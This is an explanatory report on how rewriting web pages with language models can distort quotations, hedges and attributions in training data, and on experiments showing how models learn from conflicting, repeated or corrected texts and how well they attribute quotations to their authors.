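Altered quotations can pass even more easily than wrong names. BERTScore is designed to give credit for synonyms, since a paraphrase is supposed to use different words. If "We cannot promise a safe crossing" becomes "We cannot guarantee a safe crossing", the score barely drops, whether or not the words are inside quotation marks. The length test has no lower limit, so dropping the speaker's name doesn't make a paraphrase fail it.

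SynPro uses the same thresholds but applies them more strictly, giving a rephrased page no reward for faithfulness unless it passes all three tests. For the questions and answers, where the format has to change, a small judge model classifies the output as faithful or unfaithful. Yu and Xiong trained this judge on 10,000 labels from a larger model, and it was right 95% of the time on validation data.

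SynPro also rewards text that seems useful to the model in its current state. To measure this, the developers train the model briefly on a set of reference tasks and check how much easier the rewritten text becomes to predict. This reward shifted the questions towards factual details, which rose from 45% to 54% of the output, but it does not measure whether those details are right.

### What the fidelity audits measured

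Yu and Xiong checked 30,000 RePro rewrites by splitting each original page into key points and recording whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted each one. The rewrites supported 95% of the key points, the highest share of any method they compared, and omitted up to 92% fewer than WRAP or ReWire rewrites did.

This is good evidence that rewriting preserves the gist, but a quotation must also preserve the exact words. If a page quotes Helen Marsh as saying "We cannot promise a safe crossing before spring", the key point is presumably that a safe crossing before spring is uncertain. A rewrite can keep that point while changing the words inside the quotation marks.

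RePro's printed examples include small changes of this kind. The Gallipoli page gave the number of deaths for each country. The rewrite keeps all five numbers but calls them "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. The rewrite of a page about a philosophy article keeps the names of the three philosophers whose work the article discusses, but drops the DOI, an identifier readers could use to find the article. But the rewrite of a page about a magazine shoot names the model, photographer and stylist correctly.

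Yu and Xiong tested SynPro on 1,000 pages that they had not used to train the rewriter. The rephrased versions had an average BERTScore of 0.75, against 0.68 for the untrained model. A second similarity measure, which wasn't part of the reward, averaged 0.94. The judge model classed 96.1% of the question-and-answer output as faithful, compared with 34.8% for the untrained model. That last comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the same judge supplied the reward during training, and a rewriter can learn to satisfy a particular judge.

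Yu and Xiong therefore added an independent check on names. They ran named-entity recognition software on the question-and-answer texts and compared the results with the original pages. Recall of named entities was above 80% in 76% of the samples, compared with 62% for the untrained model.

The figure is only partly reassuring, because about a quarter of the samples did not get above 80%, and those that did could still contain errors. If a sample had 20 names, three could be missing or wrong and recall would still be 85%. It is also not entirely clear what the paper counted. Recall normally means the share of the page's names that survive, but a set of up to eight questions can hardly repeat most of the names on a long page. The paper may instead have measured the share of names in the output that also appear on the page, which would count invented names as errors but not omitted ones. Either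 way, the check covers only the questions and answers, and Yu and Xiong report no such figure for the rephrased pages.

A rewrite can also keep a name but lose its connection to a statement. One printed example comes from a page about the American militia system that reports a complaint by Alexander Hamilton. The second of three successive versions of the rewriter produced a question about who had complained, with Hamilton as the answer. This attribution is clear and correct, and arguably easier to learn from than the original sentence. The excerpts from the other two versions don't mention him.

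The first version contains a worse mistake. According to the page, many people treasured the militia because it left the government no excuse to keep a standing army, but the question asks which system people "criticized" for doing that. A check on names would not reveal this reversal.

Another example contains part of a quotation from a page of advice on exam nerves. The page suggests what students can say to their anxiety, which it calls a monster. The suggested words include "But you need to leave for a while" and end with a quotation mark. SynPro's version changes this to "you need to take a break beforehand" and drops the quotation mark, so an order to the monster now reads like advice to the student. The new wording is no longer presented as an exact quotation, but nothing shows that these were words for the student to say.

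### Hedged statements that became confident

The most detailed error count comes from French medical text. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work for the healthcare company Doctolib, had a language model rewrite web pages as other kinds of documents, such as clinical notes or drug information sheets, to increase the density of medical terms. The final corpus has 13.6 million rewritten documents.

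They then took 501 pairs of originals and rewrites and had another language model look for three kinds of error. The numbers of pairs here follow from the published percentages:

| Error | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 9.0% | 45 |
| Altered negation | 1.6% | 8 |
| Changed clinical relation | 3.6% | 18 |
| At least one of these | 10.4% | 52 |

The researchers checked by hand the 45 pairs that the judge had flagged for invented facts. Most did contain invented facts, but the rest were mistakes by the judge, such as flagging a harmless explanation of something already on the page. The researchers did not report a similar check of the pairs that the judge had passed, so they may have missed other errors.

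The sample also underrepresents ordinary web pages, which make up nearly 90% of the corpus but only a third of the sample. The rest of the sample is PDF documents and Wikipedia articles in equal numbers. Inventions tended to occur when the original was thin or messy, which is probably more common among ordinary web pages than Wikipedia articles. If so, 10.4% is too low for the corpus as a whole.

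Before choosing a rewriter, Huang and colleagues tested 19 model setups on a smaller sample. The one they chose scored 4.71 out of 5 for factuality and 4.52 for faithfulness. Those scores cover only the rewrites with the most medical terms, but they show that the average can be high even when roughly one document in eleven contains an invented fact.

The audit also found that some rewrites turned hedged statements into confident ones, even though the prompt included instructions to copy words such as "suspected", "possible" and "probable" exactly, and never to turn a negative statement into a positive one. One rewrite reversed the meaning of a guideline on prescribing.

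One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen to a person's statement. A customer asks an essential-oil shop whether she can replace the black pepper oil in a bronchitis blend with another oil. The shop's representative replies that this seems quite feasible to them and suggests 30 drops. In the rewrite, written as a pharmacist's information sheet, the reply becomes a "validated" change of dosage, with no mention of the representative or the "seems to me". Huang and colleagues present this as an example of a rewrite that adds no clinical facts. That is true in a narrow sense, since the oils and the number of drops are unchanged, but the shop's opinion now sounds like medical guidance.

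RePro's job interview example is a milder case of the same change. A candidate wrote "i THINK" before working out the answer to a programming question, and the rewrite gives the same answer without the "think". The answer is correct, so the change does no harm, but a reader can no longer tell that the candidate was unsure.

Under the medical prompt, the rewriter should also replace blank or blacked-out names with realistic fictional ones. This helps train software that removes personal details from medical records. On a news page, the same instruction could attach a real statement to an invented speaker.

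These error rates can't be applied directly to chatbots, because the models that Huang and colleagues trained label and classify text and do not write answers. Turning a forum post into a clinical note also changes the text more than RePro's paraphrasing does, so RePro may well make fewer errors of this kind. But the finding that an explicit instruction to preserve doubt was not enough does carry over.

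### Better scores with rewritten text

Developers have good reasons to use rewritten text in spite of these errors. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of three sizes on filtered web text, with and without ReWire's output, and tested them on 22 tasks. In this table, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

| Model size | Filtered web text | With rewritten text | Filtered from twice as much web text |
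|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.425 |

At every model size, adding the rewrites helped more than doubling the pool of web pages did. (The 3-billion figure is for a mix with 60% original text. An equal mix scored 0.364.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the largest model went from 33% to 45%. But when Nguyen and colleagues used rewritten text alone, the two smaller models did worse than with filtered web text.

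RePro improved the average score by between 3.7% and 14.5% compared with web text alone. The results also suggest that faithfulness to the original page itself improves scores. When Yu and Xiong removed the three faithfulness tests from the reward, their smallest model's average score fell from 0.217 to 0.195, close to the 0.190 it reached without any rewritten text.

These results make it unlikely that rewriting causes widespread errors in a model. They don't settle the question for quotations, partly because none of the tasks in RePro's list, which range from everyday physics to Jeopardy clues, is designed to check who said something or in what words. Even TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, would give an average score in which errors in quotations could easily go unnoticed.

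Quotations can also be much rarer in web text than the facts that such tests ask about. The boiling point of water appears on a huge number of pages, so one bad rewrite hardly matters. A remark by a local official may appear on a single page, and if the rewriter changes it, the training data may contain no correct copy. A model could improve on all 22 tasks while learning more misquotations of this kind.

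Unfaithful rewriting can even lead to a higher score. In RePro's comparison at 1.4 billion parameters, ReWire did slightly better than RePro on questions about world knowledge (0.312 against about 0.30), although it strays much further from the page. Yu and Xiong think that the 70-billion-parameter rewriter added facts from its own training. Such additions help with questions about well-known facts, but the same background knowledge is a risk for quotations, because the rewriter might replace the words on the page with a more familiar version or attribute them to a more famous person.

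A developer could test this by training two models on the same rewritten pages, with the original quotations restored in one model's copy, and then asking both models about those quotations. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

### No special protection for quotations

The prompts for WRAP, ReWire, RePro and SynPro don't mention quotations or speakers. RePro's instructions are to preserve "factual details", which could include both, but also to paraphrase the text, with no exception for words inside quotation marks. The medical prompt's long list of things to copy exactly, from drug names to lab values, doesn't include quoted speech. None of the audits in these papers counts altered quotations or checks whether a statement still has the right speaker.

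Instructing the model to leave quotations unchanged would probably not be enough to preserve them. The open rewriting model that Wang and colleagues tested had such an instruction in its prompt and still reworded most of the quotations.

Software could protect quotations more reliably by replacing each one with a placeholder before rewriting and restoring the original words afterwards. It could also reject any rewrite containing a quotation that does not appear word for word on the original page. Yu and Xiong suggest adding more verifiable rewards to RePro, such as a checklist, which could easily include an exact match for quotations.

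Attributions are harder to protect than the wording of quotations, because an exact-match check would miss a rewrite that swaps the speakers of two quotations. A check would have to identify who says what in both texts and compare them, which probably requires another language model that makes its own errors. Even a faithful rewrite will repeat any wrong attribution in the original page.

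## Training experiments: what a model learns when its texts disagree

A model's training data can contain the same quotation many times, credited to the right speaker on some pages and to a wrong one on others. Nothing in pretraining marks either version as correct, so the simplest prediction is that the model learns how often each speaker is credited.

Suppose 60 separately written pages credit a quotation to Helen Marsh, and 20 copies of one article credit it to Helen Swamp. Let f be the share of pages with the wrong name, and p the probability that the model gives to that name. The average loss at the name is then

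−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = f. A model that fits its data perfectly therefore gives each name a probability equal to its share of the pages. That share depends on what near-duplicate removal does to the 20 copies and on whether they all contain the same mistake:

| Pages left after near-duplicate removal | Share of the most common wrong name |
|---|---|
| 60 correct, 1 wrong | 1.6% |
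| 60 correct, 20 with the same wrong name | 25% |
| 60 correct, 20 with three wrong names (7, 7 and 6 copies) | 8.75% |
| 60 correct, 20 with a different wrong name each | 1.25% |

Spinning the copies so that they all survive makes the wrong name 15 times as common if the copies share one mistake. If each copy garbles the name differently, a quarter of the pages are still wrong, but no single wrong name appears on more than 1.25% of them.

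If the 60 correct pages are reprints of one story and deduplication keeps only one copy, 20 pages with the same wrong name make up 95% of the 21 pages left.

The name a user sees also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. If the wrong name has a probability of 25%, a chatbot that always picks the most probable name never gives it, while one that samples from the probabilities gives it a quarter of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, reduces this to 10% of the time.

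Real models may not match frequencies this neatly. If they somehow favored correct information, spun pages would matter less than the table suggests.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

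In one problem, the correct simplification of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. In one set of training data the errors were random, so the incorrect solution might end in 2x + 11. In another set, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the incorrect answer is 2x + 5.

The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows why this is misleading when errors can take many forms. If a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong and that there are ten possible wrong answers, it gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is then more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

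Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. These are the results in percent:

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Consistent false rule: share |
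|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was nine points above the baseline. This advantage looks four times as large in the pairwise score. On a separate set of problems, the share at that size was almost the same, 59.4%.

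The smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main data, partly because very small models spread probability over answers they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong answers were shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. With answers of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The difference between random and consistent errors also appeared in models of a newer design with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against consistent ones.

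One consistent error, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, was an exception. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that an error will do as well as the truth.

Predictable errors had more effect than random ones, even when the size of the error varied. In another experiment, wrong answers were off by one of ten amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. The larger models partly learned this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. They still gave the correct answer about twice the probability of the particular wrong answer in the data. The models may have moved towards the errors, or only become less sure of the correct answer.

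### Scattered errors and the most likely answer

The pairwise score is a poor measure of whether a model favors the truth, but whether the errors are scattered still matters to users because a chatbot normally gives one answer. If 20 pages give the right speaker and 60 pages each give a different wrong one, three quarters of the pages are wrong. A model with no preference for the truth would still assign the right name a probability of 25% and each wrong name 1.25%, so a chatbot that picks the most probable name would answer correctly.

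Krestnikov found a similar difference when the models wrote out solutions to 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was already 15 percentage points at 12 million parameters, where the share on the main data indicated no preference.

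The effect of consistent errors depends heavily on how common they are. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models ranked the wrong answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise score is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

It took many more random errors to overwhelm the correct answer. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training texts would give the correct answer a share of 20%. The actual share was 36%, or 31% among answers of equal length.

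### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov's other main experiment is closer to damaged quotations because it changed names in ordinary prose. Software found the named entities, such as people, places, organizations and dates, in 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. It then made two kinds of false paragraph:

- For random substitution, it replaced each entity with a random one of the same type, so "France" might become "Brazil" in one paragraph and "Norway" in another.
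- For consistent substitution, it used one fixed mapping throughout, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

Each model trained on an even mix of true and false paragraphs. The test used 2,000 pairs of paragraphs that were not in the training data and measured how often the model found the true version easier to predict:

| Parameters | Random substitution | Consistent substitution |
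|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 69.5% | 48.7% |
| 12 million | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| 26 million | 71.5% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 71.4% | 45.9% |

The score of 70% in the random column isn't evidence that the models filtered out random name changes or preferred the true names, and neither are the separate scores for people (72%) and organizations (67%). These are pairwise scores, and a typical paragraph had eight entities to replace, so the number of possible false versions is enormous. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore score close to 100%, and that is the baseline for this column.

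The consistent column is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one false version, so the baseline is 50%. The models did not favor the true names. This result is less clean than the mathematical one because only 1% of the pairs had equal length, so Krestnikov could not properly control for length.

Krestnikov also tried the share measure on paragraphs with a single entity. Each still had about 2,760 possible false versions, and even a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct version no more than 5.6% of the probability. For consistent substitution, only 25 problems had answers of equal length. The correct share was 52.4%, plus or minus 4 points, which fits the main result but adds little to it.

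Another limitation, more important for quotations, is that the test paragraphs were new to the models. The tests therefore measured whether text with swapped names looked as plausible as text with the real ones, but not whether a model that had read two versions of the same statement would remember the right name.

### Style, spelling and agreement with other texts

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested memory for conflicting statements. They invented two sets of facts for each of 1,000 fictional people, such as two birth dates and two universities. Five texts in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. After fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2 on these texts, they checked to which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

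Each figure below is the percentage of cases in which the model favored the version from the kind of text named first. The versions of each fact appeared equally often, and each had only one form, so 50% is a fair baseline.

| Comparison | All facts | Birth date | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper style over novel style | 63.9 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper style over social media style | 60.7 | 77.6 | 61.3 | 52.5 |
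| Newspaper style over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 55.5 | 50.3 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.4 | 54.0 |

The model favored newspaper style over novel style even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. The effect was large for dates but much smaller for the names of universities and companies.

Clumsy spun text might therefore count for somewhat less in training, as misspelled text did. However, the misspelled biographies contained words like "edukashun", whereas a spinner usually puts correctly spelled words in the wrong places. A fluent rewrite in newspaper style would not count for less, and could even count for more than a correct forum post.

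Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their data. To test this, they started biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some people, additional texts supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then also favored that group for people about whom there was no additional evidence. When both groups had equal support, it favored neither.

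The same method could reverse the preference for newspaper style. When nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, the model came to favor the novels' version of new facts. A spam site whose pages mostly contradict other sources might therefore lose influence during training, if the model can tell which pages come from it. But a site that copies mostly accurate news would almost always agree with other sources, so the model could come to favor its occasional wrong quotations as well.

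A model can also learn both versions. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave four models two biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies conflicted in one detail, such as the person's university. The researchers then measured how the models' uncertainty changed from one layer to the next.

In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell through the middle layers whether or not the model had been trained on conflicting facts. In the last eight layers, it rose again in the model trained on the conflicts, as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. A wrong version can therefore affect an answer without replacing the right one.

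Pham and colleagues also changed the internal activity of single layers to see whether the model would switch its answer. At one late layer of GPT-2 XL, it did so in 21% of cases with invented people but only 9% with real-world facts. Conflicts about real people may therefore be harder to trace inside a model than the artificial ones in most of these experiments.

### How many copies it takes

A model can repeat a wrong name only if it has learned it. To test how often a model has to see a fact to learn it, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varied wording. Their 42.5-million-parameter model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

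*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with real email addresses from Enron's archive. The tests recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) calls such jumps phase transitions.

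If there is a threshold, spinning can matter more than in the Helen Swamp example. Reflection AI trained on its English web text about one and a half times, so a single wrong page would count as 1.5 exposures and 20 surviving copies as 30. Lu and Zhang's small model almost never learns a name after 1.5 exposures but often learns one after 30.

This affects obscure quotations most. Suppose a quotation appears with the right name on three pages and with the same wrong name on 20 spun copies. The wrong name is then on 87% of the pages, and the right one gets only 4.5 exposures, which may be too few for the model to learn it.

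These thresholds come from small models, and larger models may need fewer exposures. Lu and Zhang found that training with less precise, 4-bit arithmetic required about 1.5 times as many exposures in web text to reach the same recall, although the usual measure of the model's quality differed by only 2%. A model trained this way could therefore fail to learn rare facts, both right and wrong, without its developer noticing.

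Spun copies are also not exact repetitions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of the original wording, where an exact copy counts as 1:

| Altered copy | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
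| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

If these contributions simply add up, 20 lightly spun copies would have the effect of 12 or 13 exact ones, and 20 GPT-4o paraphrases the effect of about seven. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. When 10% of the tokens were replaced, a copy had 0.65 of the effect of an exact one if the replacements were sensible and 0.54 if they were random.

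That measures memory for the exact text, but variation helps a model learn facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes enough variation in wording as crucial for a model to acquire knowledge and not just memorize a text. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 facts when the training examples had varied, and 2.9% when they had repeated one statement.

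A model might therefore learn a misattribution better from 20 differently worded articles that name the same wrong speaker than from 20 identical ones. It would probably learn the quotation's wording better from the identical articles, because each paraphrase may change different words and the model needs the exact sequence to quote correctly.

Exposure also affects which of two people a model picks. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that used 40 training sentences per person and varied how often each name appeared with particular facts. More exposure moved the later preference in the same direction in all nine runs, but the average effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama. Different models trained on the same spun pages might therefore repeat the wrong name at different rates.

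### Pages that print an error to correct it

Some pages repeat a false quotation only to correct it. A simple count of how often a name and the quoted words appear together could still include such a page as evidence for the error. Ideally, training on the page would teach the model that the quotation is false.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests that models can learn false claims even from documents clearly marked as false. The researchers trained models on made-up documents that presented false claims as facts. Adding clear disclaimers weakened the models' belief in only the most outrageous claims, even though the models could easily recognize the disclaimers when asked about them directly.

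In experiments described in Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models were trained on text saying that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 meters, along with statements that this was untrue. Naming the real winner reduced belief in the claim, but with such corrections the average belief rate across six false claims was still 39.9%. A correction that gives the accurate quotation is therefore probably more useful for training than one that only calls the old version wrong.

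Both sets of experiments gave models a short period of additional training on many documents about a few false claims. In pretraining, a correction would be one page among billions, possibly alongside many accurate accounts of the same event. In the forum discussion of *Negation neglect*, as this effect is called, one participant asked for examples outside the laboratory, and a commenter suggested that pretraining may work differently.

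### From equations to quotations

The small advantage that Krestnikov found for correct answers may not exist for quotations. A model can work out that 3 × 5 is 15 from thousands of other multiplications, but no general rule determines who made a particular remark, so the right speaker can be as arbitrary to the model as a wrong one.

Context may help somewhat. If many other pages link Helen Marsh to the River Trust, "Helen Swamp of the Stream Confidence" fits badly with what the model has learned. But if the wrong name belongs to one of Marsh's colleagues at the River Trust, the context fits both people equally well.

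The mixtures in these experiments are also artificial. Usually, half of Krestnikov's training texts were wrong, and Li and colleagues used as many texts for each false fact as for the competing version. Nobody knows the corresponding proportions for real quotations. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses real disagreements between web documents, but it tests finished models and doesn't control what they trained on. Chatbots are also trained further after pretraining, which could make them more careful about uncertain attributions.

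Synonym spinners probably produce both scattered and consistent errors. SpinBot turned "artificial intelligence" into three different phrases across runs, so a model would partly split its probability among those errors. But if the spinner's dictionary has only one replacement for a surname, every copy with a changed name will have the same wrong name.

Language models usually keep names when they reword a text, so a correct attribution tends to stay correct, but 20 rewrites of an article that names the wrong speaker will mostly repeat that name. Near-duplicate removal can miss these rewrites, and their wording is varied and fluent. These experiments suggest that such copies could teach a model more misattributions than "Helen Swamp" would, even though each rewrite is faithful to its source page.

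## Tests of finished models: naming the speaker and judging the source

A chatbot can answer a question about a quotation from what it retained in training or from documents found in a web search. Knowing which it used helps trace errors. A wrong name given from memory may come from a page in the training data or may be a guess. If the documents contain the right name and the answer is still wrong, the error arose while the model was using them.

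### Naming the author from memory

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriBench, a direct test of this kind of memory. The researchers gave 11 models short quotations without any search results. The main set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people. One prompt asked for the author, and the other asked only for a brief summary of the quotation's context, as a curious reader might. The models had to answer in one sentence, with reasoning switched off or, in one case, set to low.

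GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations when the prompt asked for one, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well. At least six of the 11 models stayed below 10%. The study also reports how often the models gave no name, so the remaining answers must contain wrong names. These are the results in percent:

| Model and prompt | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
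| GPT-5.1, asked for the author | 26.7 | 60.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.1, asked for the context | 13.0 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, asked for the author | 22.5 | 66.5 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, asked for the context | 16.4 | 49.2 | 34.4 |

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 named the wrong person more than twice as often as the right one. In 13% of replies it gave no name, and some of these, such as "I cannot attribute this quote", warned the user. The scoring may have missed other warnings, because the software only looks for names and would count "possibly Helen Marsh" as a plain attribution.

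When the prompt asked for the context, GPT-5.1 left the author out of 58% of its answers. Berman and colleagues call this "suppression", though they accept that omitting the author isn't necessarily wrong if nobody asked for the name. They conclude that models often have the right name available but don't give it.

But the omissions did not make the remaining names more accurate. Of GPT-5.1's answers that contained a name, 31% were right with each prompt, and for Kimi K2.5 the share was 25% with each. If the models had left out names mainly when they were unsure, these shares should have risen. The true share for the context prompt could be somewhat higher, because the software may have counted people mentioned only as context as wrong authors.

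In another version of the test, the prompt also contained five quotations with their authors, including the right one. The models answered the direct question almost perfectly. When asked for the context, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in only about 4% of cases, but DeepSeek-V3.1 failed in 17%. Those failures can't come from a gap in the training data, because the name was in the prompt. Adding the words "mentioning the author if relevant" brought every model close to 100%.

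Identifying a speaker from a text is much easier than recalling one from memory. For example, *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for a specialized model that uses the text of a novel to identify which character says each line.

### Gaps between groups of authors

Models recognize famous authors more often, so Berman and colleagues matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. Even after this matching, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right about ten percentage points more often for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. When asked for the context, the 11 models on average omitted the names of White women and Black men 10 points more often than those of White men, and the names of Black women 15 points more often.

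A second set of 7,656 quotations compares four racial groups without regard to gender. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian and Latino authors.

A simple difference in exposure doesn't seem to explain this. For 3,188 of the quotations, the researchers searched Google for the full text and the author's name. The median number of results was between 30 and 36 in all four groups. These medians fall in the range where Lu and Zhang's small model learned some facts and missed others, although Google results are only a rough guide to a model's training data.

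Guessing may be part of the explanation. Berman and colleagues point out that a model can infer an author from the kind of thing that person would say. If those guesses favor White men, they will be right more often when the author is a White man. Comparing the wrong names with the right ones would show whether this happens, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

### How reliable the answers are

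AttriBench takes its quotations and authors from JSTET, a collection of 500,000 quotations created to suggest fitting quotations for images. Its creators had no particular reason to trace each quotation to its original source. Berman and colleagues discarded any quotation that appeared in the collection under several names, then checked 200 of the remaining quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author.

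An error rate of 1% would mean about 80 wrong answers among the 7,964 quotations. Because the estimate comes from a sample of 200, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, or about 285 quotations. That is still far too few to explain why GPT-5.1 got nearly three quarters of the 7,964 wrong.

A bigger problem for studying misattribution is that the description of the check omits what the 200 quotations were checked against. If they were checked against another quotation website, both sites could contain the same mistake. A model that had learned a popular misattribution would then get a point for repeating it, and one that named the true author would lose a point.

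AttriBench discards quotations with several names, which also removes many cases where the web disagrees about the speaker. It is therefore better at measuring memory for undisputed quotations than at finding errors learned from reworded pages. It can't detect altered quotations, because the prompt supplies the quotation's wording.

The scores are also getting old, since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and there appear to be no published AttriBench scores for newer models. A chatbot with web search and normal reasoning would probably do much better than 27%, especially for a well-known quotation. The result for obscure quotations is still a reason to distrust a confident answer that a chatbot gives without searching.

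### Popular misquotations and a term that means nothing

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of popular misconceptions, includes questions about misquotations. When it was released, models often repeated the popular version of a story. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports recent scores for a version with two possible answers per question, where guessing would give 50%. Four models scored between 81% and 85% when given ten search results. These scores combine all the test's subjects. Even a perfect score on the misquotation questions would be weak evidence of how a model handles reworded news, because many web pages correct the famous misquotations.

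The clearest case of an error passing from documents into models is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", which had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two accidents. When two papers from the 1950s were digitized, the software joined "vegetative" from one column of text to "electron" from another. Decades later, the term turned up in Iranian papers, apparently through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

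The researchers then gave several models snippets from the old papers to see how each would continue them. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the nonsense term, but GPT-3 did so consistently. The 17 most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what developers have disclosed about their training data, Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the term from Common Crawl.

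This is stronger evidence than any available for a reworded quotation, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, so it may be better at memorizing rare phrases. Continuing a snippet of an old paper is different from answering a question about microscopes, where a model might never use the term.

The case is only an analogy for quotations, since the error came from scanning and translation and involved no speaker. It is very useful because a model is very unlikely to invent a term as odd as "vegetative electron microscopy". The same is true of "Helen Swamp of the Stream Confidence". But a model that credits a remark to the wrong politician could have learned the error from a web page or picked a plausible name.

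### Repeating a weak source

Web search can find the right speaker, but it can also return pages that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source of a statement affects a model's answer in such cases, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place, product or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer without any sources. They then added invented sources and measured it again:

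preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources. If this rises to 62% when the source is a government agency for A and a social media user for B, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for answer A itself. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables, since models often favor whichever comes first or last.

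The ranking was mostly sensible. Models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored information with any named source over information with none, and newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one.

Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways:

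| How the prompt presented the users' version | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, with two users named as its source | 6.2 |

In both cases with a repeated table, every model came to favor the social media version, even when one user was repeating himself. Two users agreeing in a single table had very little effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it.

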